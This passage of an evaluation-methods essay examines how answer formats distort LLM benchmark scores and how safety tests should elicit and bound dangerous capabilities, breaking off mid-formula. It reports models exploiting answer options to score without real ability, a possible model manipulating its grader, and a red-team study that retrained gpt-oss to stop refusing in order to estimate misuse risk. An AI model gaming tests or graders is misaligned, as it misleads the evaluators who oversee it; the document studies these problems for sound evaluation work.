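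A strong preference can make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly, but the formula assumes that preferences affect only guesses. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two older open models, BLOOM 7B and Pythia 6.9B, 1,000 math questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the answer letters. Both models produced only B and C, so neither could have scored above 50%, regardless of its math ability.

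Several groups have proposed corrections:

- *PageRecall* asks each question in three orders and takes a majority vote. Accuracy on its development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but this came from only two changed answers.
- *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduces PriDe, which estimates how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of content and removes that part from its predictions. It adds little computation and needs no answer key.
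- Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, compare the letter preference to a student's habit of choosing A when unsure. They offer a variant of MMLU meant to separate test-taking skill from performance on the task.
- *ABCD* (2026) gives every option the same label, has the model write out the full answer, and matches that text to the closest option by similarity of meaning.

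The last of these removes the need for binding, but the model still sees the options.

### Judging each answer alone

Cloze scoring avoids letters, but the score depends on how natural the answer's wording is as well as on whether the model knows the answer, as the whirlpool bath example showed. It also prevents the model from comparing the options. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, gives the example of "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as an option. Puppy is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimates that 31% of ARC-Challenge and 21% of ARC-Easy are hard to answer without seeing the alternatives.

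Borchmann then scored the same models with the options hidden and with the options shown.

| | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | ARC-Easy, cloze | ARC-Easy, lettered | OpenBookQA, cloze | OpenBookQA, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 82 | 80 | 93 | 45 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 93 | 84 | 98 | 48 | 89 |
| Mistral Large | 67 | 95 | 86 | 98 | 53 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 95 | 83 | 99 | 47 | 96 |

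When models see all the options and answer with a letter, the gap between the "Challenge" and "Easy" sets mostly disappears. On OpenBookQA, Qwen 2.5 72B goes from far below the human score of 92% to above it. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, Llama 3.1 70B rises from 52% to 76%, and the best model scores about five points below people. The earlier, larger gap came from an unfair comparison, because people had seen all the options and the models had not. Other researchers had used that gap as evidence that language models lack social common sense. The same mistake can occur wherever an expert baseline serves as a cut-off.

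The format also distorted apparent progress between generations of models. For the preprint version, *In Case You Missed It* (2024), Borchmann re-ran twelve models to work out which format their developers had used. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an improvement of 35.5 points. Scoring both models the same way reduced the improvement to 6.8 points under cloze scoring and 11.7 under lettered scoring.

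Borchmann concludes that evaluators should show the options in nearly all multiple-choice tests. The exceptions are tests of pure text continuation, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and yes-or-no questions, where listing the options adds nothing. But being able to compare the options probably doesn't explain the whole gain from showing them. If a model guessed at random on the 31% of ARC-Challenge questions that need comparison, and got them all right once it saw the options, its score would rise by about 23 points. Three of the four models in the table gained 28 points or more.

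How the questions were selected may explain part of the rest. According to *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced ARC, a question went into the Challenge set only if two simple programs both got it wrong. One searched for matching text, and the other counted which words tend to occur together. Cloze scores also depend on how well an answer's words go with the question's, so the set may contain unusually many questions where cloze scoring favors a wrong answer.

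### Whether the kind of task decides

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, using per-token normalization for cloze scoring. These are the average scores with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
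| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Models score higher on exam questions when they answer with a letter, but cloze scoring gives higher scores on the three tests that ask for a natural continuation. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn by predicting how text continues. Solved examples narrow the gaps, but the worse format often still scores lower even with ten examples. The PIQA result conflicts with Borchmann's advice to show the options on that benchmark.

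The pattern is strong for these models, but the best format depends on the model as well as the question. StoryCloze asks for the ending of a story, and Codex scored 97.4% on it by letter and at most 84.0% by cloze. A model that is good enough at binding can apparently do better with letters even on a continuation task.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing a format for each question. They first wrote grammatical rules, under which a question gets cloze scoring only if an answer can complete it as a sentence. When a small classifier trained on those rules chose the formats, average scores were 17.0 points lower on OpenBookQA and 7.9 lower on MMLU than with the better single format for the whole benchmark. They then trained the classifier on which format each model had done better with. This raised average scores by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag, but lowered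 them by 1.2 on MMLU. They conclude that fixed formats understate what models can do.

The failure of the rules means that people can't easily tell from a question which format will suit a model. The gains are harder to interpret because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options under lettered scoring and gets 53% under cloze scoring. A classifier that chose letters whenever the first option was correct, and cloze otherwise, would raise the model's score to about 76% without finding any hidden ability. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, rose from about 53% to 81.2% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Lee and colleagues' comparison of whole benchmarks doesn't use the classifier, so this problem doesn't affect it.

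### Finding the answer without the question

Showing a model the answer options lets it compare them, but it can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions that were not in its training data.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
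| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Two of these benchmarks are attempts to fix earlier versions. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, was cut to two options per question after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, yet its options give away the answer more often than the original's. Adding options written by a language model doesn't help either. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with extra wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and accuracy from the options alone rose even though chance accuracy fell. Researchers have also found option-only shortcuts in the biology questions of WMDP, a safety test.

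These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not rely on shortcuts when it can read the question.

Models that pick the right option without seeing the question are not always relying on a shallow shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks and read samples of the reasoning they wrote. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Some of the reasoning was shallow. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options, and chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was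 correct, because the hidden question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled some out, or tried to reconstruct the question. On ARC, the reconstructed question had the same meaning as the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that this takes real skill, although they can't rule out that the models remembered the benchmark. But it is a different skill from answering without options, and someone with a practical problem seldom has a list that contains the solution.

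Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the advantage when models do see the question. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Let *A*_MC be a model's accuracy with *k* options and *A*_FT its accuracy when it writes an answer without them. Their measure of exploitation, rearranged, is:

$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

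The term in brackets is the score from knowledge plus random guessing. For a model that knows half of the answers on a four-option test, this is again 62.5%. If that model scored 85%, its exploitation would be 22.5 percentage points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Random guessing would account for only part of that gap. Reasoning models sometimes worked out an answer and then chose the nearest option, but this explained only about 23% of the questions that they got right only with options. Some of the gap may also come from the grading, because Raman and colleagues graded written answers with a matching program, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently or has too many decimal places.

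### Grading a written answer against a reference

Chandak and colleagues want answer matching to replace multiple choice. To test it, they asked how well each method agrees with a trusted grading of the model's written answers. They use Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by luck. If *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two gradings agree and *P*ₑ the share expected by chance, then:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2$$

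where *p̄* is the average share that the two gradings mark correct. Suppose 50 of 100 written answers are right. The lettered version gives the model a mark for 48 of those 50 questions and for 32 of the other 50. The two methods agree on 66 questions, *p̄* is 0.65 and *P*ₑ is 0.545, so π is only 0.25.

The real figure for lettered scoring was almost the same. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions whose written answers a program can check reliably.

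| Method | Agreement with the reliable check (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Lettered scoring | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching to the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching to the reference answer | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors in lettered scoring came from giving the model credit for questions it got wrong when answering in its own words. Judging the options separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but the two methods often marked different questions correct. Two methods can therefore produce similar scores while giving different evidence about what the model can do.

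Chandak and colleagues hand-graded 800 responses from four leading models to questions with answers in ordinary language, taken from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded the responses with the reference answer in hand, their grades matched the human grades about as closely as the human graders matched each other. Multiple-choice scoring matched the human grades much less closely. Switching to written answers also changed the ranking of models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. It cost no more than multiple-choice testing, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

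This is good evidence that multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether a model can write a particular answer. But the study defines success as a correct written answer, so it doesn't establish that written answers are the right standard for every purpose. Testing whether a model can spot the best of several proposals, for example, would require a different standard.

Answer matching also has drawbacks that the agreement figures don't measure. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options. Removing these questions cut the datasets by more than half and increased the share of science and mathematics questions, so the new score covers a different mix of subjects. Questions with several correct answers need a reference answer for each one.

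The grading model can make mistakes too. Without a reference answer, the best grading models erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Even with a reference answer, a model under test might earn marks by writing something vague, listing several answers, or including text that manipulates the grader. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. They recommend also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching. They also advise using a grading model that anyone can download, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

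### The case for keeping multiple choice

Zhang and colleagues turned written-answer tests into multiple-choice ones. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they used wrong answers from 60 open models as the incorrect options. A model now had to produce only one letter, which cut the time to test Qwen1.5-32B from 7 hours to 13 minutes. The new format also fixed a problem with the original test, where many models had lost marks for not presenting their answers in the required form.

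Scores on the two versions correlated strongly across models, whether questions had two options, eight, or any number in between. Over ten sets with different wrong answers and option orders, a model's score had a standard deviation of only about one point. The choice of wrong answers mattered more for the correlation, which averaged 0.86 when they came from models and 0.71 when they were random numbers near the right answer.

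Zhang and colleagues also made the lettered version of MATH on which Chandak and colleagues found poor agreement. The two findings are compatible because a correlation across models shows that stronger models tend to do better in both formats, while Scott's π shows whether one model succeeds on the same questions in both. A lettered test can therefore be good enough to rank a wide range of models but still be a poor measure of what a particular model can do. A correlation of 0.86 also leaves about a quarter of the variation between models unexplained, and it doesn't establish which score in one format corresponds to a cut-off in the other.

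Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, want more tests in which models write short answers or explain their choice of option, partly because they estimate that at most 7.2% of requests to ChatGPT involve checking or comparing answers. But they think multiple choice is worth repairing as a test of comprehension and of the ability to recognize a correct answer. The main alternative, having people or models judge open-ended replies, is hard to extend to every subject and easy to game.

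Most of their repairs come from educational testing. Question writers should follow published rules and produce right and wrong options in the same way. HellaSwag fails the second requirement because people wrote its right endings and a machine wrote its wrong ones. Evaluators can check for shortcuts with paired questions that have identical options but different answers. For example, "the sun" is right for a question about what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and "rain" is right for one about what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question will get at least one of the pair wrong. Item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty, can flag faulty questions that weak models pass more often than strong ones.

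They also suggest taking off points for wrong answers and letting models abstain. A common version of this rule deducts 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, which makes the expected gain from random guessing zero:

$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1} = 0$$

However, the rule does little to prevent models from scoring through shortcuts. A model that is given only the ten options for each MMLU-Pro question and picks the right one 41% of the time would still average 0.34 points per question.

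Raman and colleagues propose having the model reason about the question before it sees the options, then choose one without further reasoning. Multiple-choice scores obtained this way remained a good proxy for written answers, and no second model is needed for grading. But many reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, which gives them another chance to exploit the options. Raman and colleagues could enforce the second step on the Qwen3 models only because those models let the user switch reasoning off.

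## The view that a safety test should count the highest score across formats

One view is that a test meant to rule out dangerous capabilities should report the best performance anyone can get from the model. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to follow OLMES or any other standard. They can try different wordings, add solved examples, connect the model to a search engine, and keep whatever works. If a model scores 55% in one format and 70% in another, the lower score isn't reassuring, because a misuser could find the better format. Trying to get the best performance from a model is called elicitation.

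### What developers have promised

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, seven of which included an elicitation clause, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Several of the clauses mention scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

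| Developer | Wording of the clause |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "maximal capability evaluations" |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | show that "researchers cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model" |
| G42 | "avoid underestimating model capabilities" |
| Google DeepMind | "equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" |
| Meta | account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" |
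| Microsoft | "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" |
| OpenAI | "approximate the full capability" that an adversary could extract |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also tells evaluators to use a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because techniques keep improving. OpenAI (2026) still describes this framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* shown in the table. In version 3.4 (2026), the company promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, which is a less specific commitment.

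The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets the most detailed requirement. Developers who sign it must use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Their tests must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their risk scenarios, and give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. The Code's examples of elicitation techniques include prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and extra computation while the model answers.

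Developers don't always meet such standards. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

None of these clauses mentions answer formats. The rule that evaluators should take the highest score across formats is an inference from the duty to elicit full capability, and it applies only to formats that someone misusing the model could use.

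### A search for the ceiling

OpenAI tried to measure a worst case before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, wanted to find the ceiling for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what this adversary might do:

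1. They trained the model to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little effect on its general ability.
2. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which therefore could no longer serve as a test of this version.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string.
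4. They tested extra techniques, including taking a majority vote over many answers and having the model choose among several possible next steps.

The biology results show how misleading a score can be without elicitation. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the expert baseline. However, the retrained version stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after targeted training.

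In cybersecurity, the training made little difference, and none of the extra techniques added more than four points. Overall, the retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The study may still have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolding simple. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably understated what those models could do. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is the safer direction for an error in a release decision.

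Their work on repeated attempts also shows a limit to counting the best result. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker can keep trying when success is obvious, such as when a program breaks in, though hundreds of failures on a live system might give the attacker away. But a person who asks a factual question usually can't tell which of ten different answers is right. If an evaluator marked a four-option question correct whenever any of ten formats produced the right letter, a model guessing at random would score about 94%. Scoring each format separately and taking the highest total avoids this problem.

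### Ruling out and ruling in

A low score on a test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even when a high score would be only weak evidence that it has it. Suppose a multiple-choice test is clearly easier than helping a beginner in a laboratory. A model that fails the test despite strong elicitation probably can't give that help. A model that passes may have the dangerous ability, but it may also know the facts without being able to coach anyone, or have found the answers through shortcuts that use only the answer options. Wallace and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their cybersecurity tests. They take a poor result as a strong sign that key skills are missing but don't treat a good one as proof of "High" capability.

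An invented example shows how taking the highest score affects both kinds of evidence. The last two columns give the factor by which each result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | ÷ 8 |
| Highest of several formats | 99% | 80% | × 1.2 | ÷ 20 |

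The factor for a pass is the first percentage divided by the second. The factor for a fail is the same ratio using the shares that fail, so in the first row it is 5% divided by 40%, or one eighth. Trying more formats makes a fail more reassuring, because fewer dangerous models fail in every format. It also makes a pass less informative, because more harmless models pass in at least one.

This reasoning has two conditions, which are that the test is easier than the dangerous task and that the model clearly fails it. OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview, a model it released in 2024, did not clearly meet both. The company concluded that the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills, and cited three multiple-choice tests:

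- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the final model scored 81%, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79%.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, a nearly final version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert baseline.
- On planning DNA cloning experiments, a nearly final version scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But these questions are hard and differ from practical coaching, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a beginner.

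These results are poor support for the claim that o1-preview wasn't dangerous, though they don't show that it was. Higher scores from better elicitation would have weakened the case for safety further, but they wouldn't have proved the model dangerous.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. Counting the highest score across formats makes this claim harder to establish, so it suits an inability argument but not a claim that a model has reached a particular level of ability.

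### The upward bias of a maximum

Even when all the formats are equally good, the highest score tends to be too high. Suppose a model takes a 300-question test in ten formats. In every format, it gets the same 150 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 150. Its expected score is 75%, but luck on the uncertain questions gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the highest of the ten will probably be above 75% by luck alone.

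If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected maximum of *n* scores is:

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here *φ* is the standard normal density and *Φ* is the probability of a value below *z*. For ten formats, *c*ₙ is about 1.54, so the highest score should be about 3.1 points above the mean.

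| Number of formats | Expected excess of the highest score when *σ* is 2 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

This bias is small compared with the gaps of 20 or 30 points between cloze and lettered scoring, but it matters near a cut-off. If the cut-off in the example is 77%, a single format would put the model above it about 16% of the time, and the highest of ten would do so about 82% of the time. The result also depends on how many formats the evaluator tried. If the expert baseline comes from people who took the test once, only the model's score gets this boost.

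The same bias can make a new model look safer than it is. The Code exempts a developer from some duties if its new model scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If the developer reported the best of ten formats for the older model and a single format for the new one, the new model could be about 3 points better and still appear equal.

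### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The usual fix is to use different questions for choosing the format and measuring the score. The evaluator splits the questions at random into two halves, runs every format on the first half, and counts only the best format's score on the second half. Luck on the first half can't inflate that score, so the model in the example again has an expected score of 75%.

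The Code doesn't prescribe this method, but its standard of "internal validity" supports it. The examples it gives include large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, and keeping test data out of training. Wallace and colleagues followed a similar principle in cybersecurity. They trained on the easier challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final measurement.

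Halving the number of questions raises the standard deviation from 2 points to nearly 3. The evaluator can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results.

Splitting the questions has a more serious drawback for a safety test. Suppose one of the ten formats has an expected score of 80% and the others 75%. With only 150 questions to choose on, the evaluator would pick the better format about six times in ten, and the expected result would be about 78%. Taking the highest score over all 300 questions would give about 80%. Splitting removes an overestimate when the formats are equivalent, but it can introduce an underestimate when they are not, which is the error that elicitation duties are meant to prevent. Using more questions to choose the format reduces the problem.

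### Test-taking skill and the cost of a false alarm

Splitting the questions removes the effect of luck but doesn't stop models from using shortcuts. If lettered scoring lets a model find answers by comparing the options, it will give the highest score on both halves. Raman and colleagues measured gains when large models saw the options, so the highest score across formats would nearly always be the lettered one. Critics can fairly object that this score partly measures test-taking skill.

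The usual reply is that a false alarm costs less than a miss. A false alarm leads to further testing or unnecessary safeguards, while a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, adding safeguards is worthwhile when:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever *p* is above about 5%. Suppose *p* starts at 10%. With the invented figures for the highest of several formats, a pass raises *p* only to about 12%, and a fail lowers it to about 0.6%. The developer should add safeguards after a pass, mainly because *p* was already above 5% and the test did not lower it.

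Policy makers and companies already accept some of this reasoning. The Code's recitals, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, endorse the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming Astra model. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and did not claim to have proved that the model had those capabilities.

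This reply has limits. If every new model passes, the test no longer helps decide which ones need safeguards. The reply also doesn't justify including every format in the maximum. Someone misusing a model can copy a prompt's wording, solved examples and tools, but seldom has the answer options. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to try many prompts that ask for written answers. It is a much weaker reason to count gains from seeing the options, unless the person could realistically narrow the problem down to a few candidates.

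Taking the maximum adds a hidden safety margin of about 1 point for two equivalent formats and 5 points for a hundred. An evaluator who wants to be cautious could instead estimate the score without this upward bias and set the cut-off lower by a stated amount. METR (2025) includes both state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins" in an example framework for developers. A stated margin can stay the same from one model to the next, and outsiders can argue about whether it is wide enough.

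## The view that scores must pass a test of measurement invariance before they are compared

Taking a model's highest score across answer formats assumes that the scores are on one scale, so that 70% when the model picks a letter is better than 65% when it writes out its answer. Specialists in psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing, would want evidence for that assumption. They treat a score as a sign of a latent ability, a skill or body of knowledge that can't be observed directly. Two scores are comparable only if both relate to that ability in the same way. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to AI rankings, noting that putting scores on the same leaderboard doesn't establish that they measure the same ability or come from equivalent procedures.

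### Equal ability, equal scores

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, set out the theory behind this requirement. Let *X* be a score, *ξ* the latent ability, *g* a group or test condition, and *F* the distribution of scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state Meredith's definition of measurement invariance as:

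$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ and } g$$

Measurement invariance means that once we know a test-taker's ability, their group or test condition gives no further information about their score. If the condition is the scoring convention, models of equal ability must have the same distribution of scores whether they answer by letter or by cloze. Groups may still differ in average ability. Because the definition covers the whole distribution, invariance fails if two formats give the same average score at some level of ability but one spreads the scores more widely.

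Testing this requires a model of how ability produces scores. The usual choice is the factor model:

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *X*ᵢ is the score on part *i* of a test. The intercept *τ*ᵢ is the expected score at an ability of zero, the loading *λ*ᵢ is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds, and *ε*ᵢ is random error. *Factorial Invariance Testing under Different Levels of Partial Loading Invariance* (French and Finch, 2016) describes four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before.

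| Level | What must be the same in both formats | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts of the test reflect which ability | Treating the two formats as tests of similar abilities |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Comparing the gaps between models |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Comparing average scores across formats |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Attributing differences in both averages and spread to ability |

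Suppose a model with ability *ξ* scores 35 + 10*ξ* on average in the lettered format and 10 + 10*ξ* in the cloze format. A weak model with an ability of 2 scores 55 by letter and 30 by cloze, and a strong one with an ability of 4 scores 75 and 50. The loadings are equal, so the gap between the models is 20 points in either format. But the intercepts differ, so comparing the weak model's lettered score with the strong model's cloze score puts the weak model ahead, 55 to 50. If the cloze loading were 5 instead of 10, the gaps would differ too, because the models would be only 10 points apart under cloze scoring.

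Real scores can look like this last case. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B was about five times as wide under lettered scoring as under cloze scoring. Unequal loadings could produce that pattern, and so could a second ability that only one format requires, such as matching answers to letters.

### How format affects a single question

A straight line works tolerably for percentages over many questions, but a single answer is either right or wrong. Item response theory therefore uses a curve for the chance of a right answer. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. The three-parameter version of the item response model is:

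$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The test-taker's ability is *θ*, and the question's difficulty *b* is on the same scale. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing rate *c* is the chance of success for a test-taker with almost no ability. Setting *c* to zero gives the two-parameter model. If every question also has the same *a*, the result is the one-parameter, or Rasch, model.

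If a question's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, the exponent is zero and the formula becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. The chance of success is then 0.50 without guessing and 0.625 with a guessing rate of 0.25.

A change of format could alter any of the three parameters. The table shows the percentage chance of a right answer to an invented question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0, and to versions of it with one parameter changed at a time.

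| Ability | Original question | Guessing rate of 0.25 | Difficulty lower by 1 | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 34 | 27 | 2 |
| −1 | 27 | 45 | 50 | 12 |
| 0 | 50 | 62.5 | 73 | 50 |
| 1 | 73 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 88 | 91 | 95 | 98 |

Guessing adds 22 points for the weakest test-taker and 3 for the strongest. Doubling the discrimination makes weak test-takers less likely to answer correctly and strong ones more likely. A format shift measured on one set of models may therefore not apply to stronger or weaker models, even if the questions are the same.

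Listing the options raises the guessing rate, and shortcuts that rely only on the options can push it well above one in four. Hiding the options makes some questions harder, such as the one about whether a puppy has the greatest mass. Cloze scoring may lower discrimination, because an answer's wording adds noise unrelated to knowledge.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found signs that guessing matters for multiple choice. They selected the most informative half of each test twice, once with the two-parameter model and once with the three-parameter model. On math problems with written answers, the typical overlap between the two selections was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the overlap was 0.59.

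But a better fit with a guessing rate doesn't prove that the AI models guessed. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, fitted item response models to HarmBench, which tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench has no answer options to guess from, yet adding a guessing rate as a third parameter cut the prediction error from 0.470 to 0.322. The extra parameter was probably compensating for some other misfit.

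### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly, depending on their group or the test format. This is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", an overall difference between groups. The distinction matters for HarmBench, where closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507. Stewart and colleagues found no question with significant DIF between the two groups after matching the models on overall tendency to refuse.

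DIF is uniform if it multiplies the odds of success by the same amount at every level of ability, as a change in difficulty does. It is non-uniform if the multiplier depends on ability. Doubling the discrimination, for example, lowers the odds at some abilities and raises them at others. A guessing rate of 0.25 raises the odds at every ability, but by a factor of about 3.8 at an ability of −2 and 1.4 at an ability of 2, so its effect is also non-uniform.

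*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) describes the classic way to detect DIF. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and combines the results. Suppose 120 models answer a question by letter and another 120 answer it by cloze. The analyst would sort all 240 into ability bands using their scores on a separate set of questions, which every model took in the same format.

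| Ability band | Format | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lettered | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Lower | Cloze | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Higher | Lettered | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Higher | Cloze | 60 | 30 | 67% |

Overall, 69 models were right by letter and 70 by cloze, so format seems to make no difference. But the cloze group happened to contain more strong models, and within each band the lettered version was easier. For band *j*, let *A* and *B* be the numbers right and wrong by letter, *C* and *D* the numbers right and wrong by cloze, and *T* the total. The combined odds ratio is:

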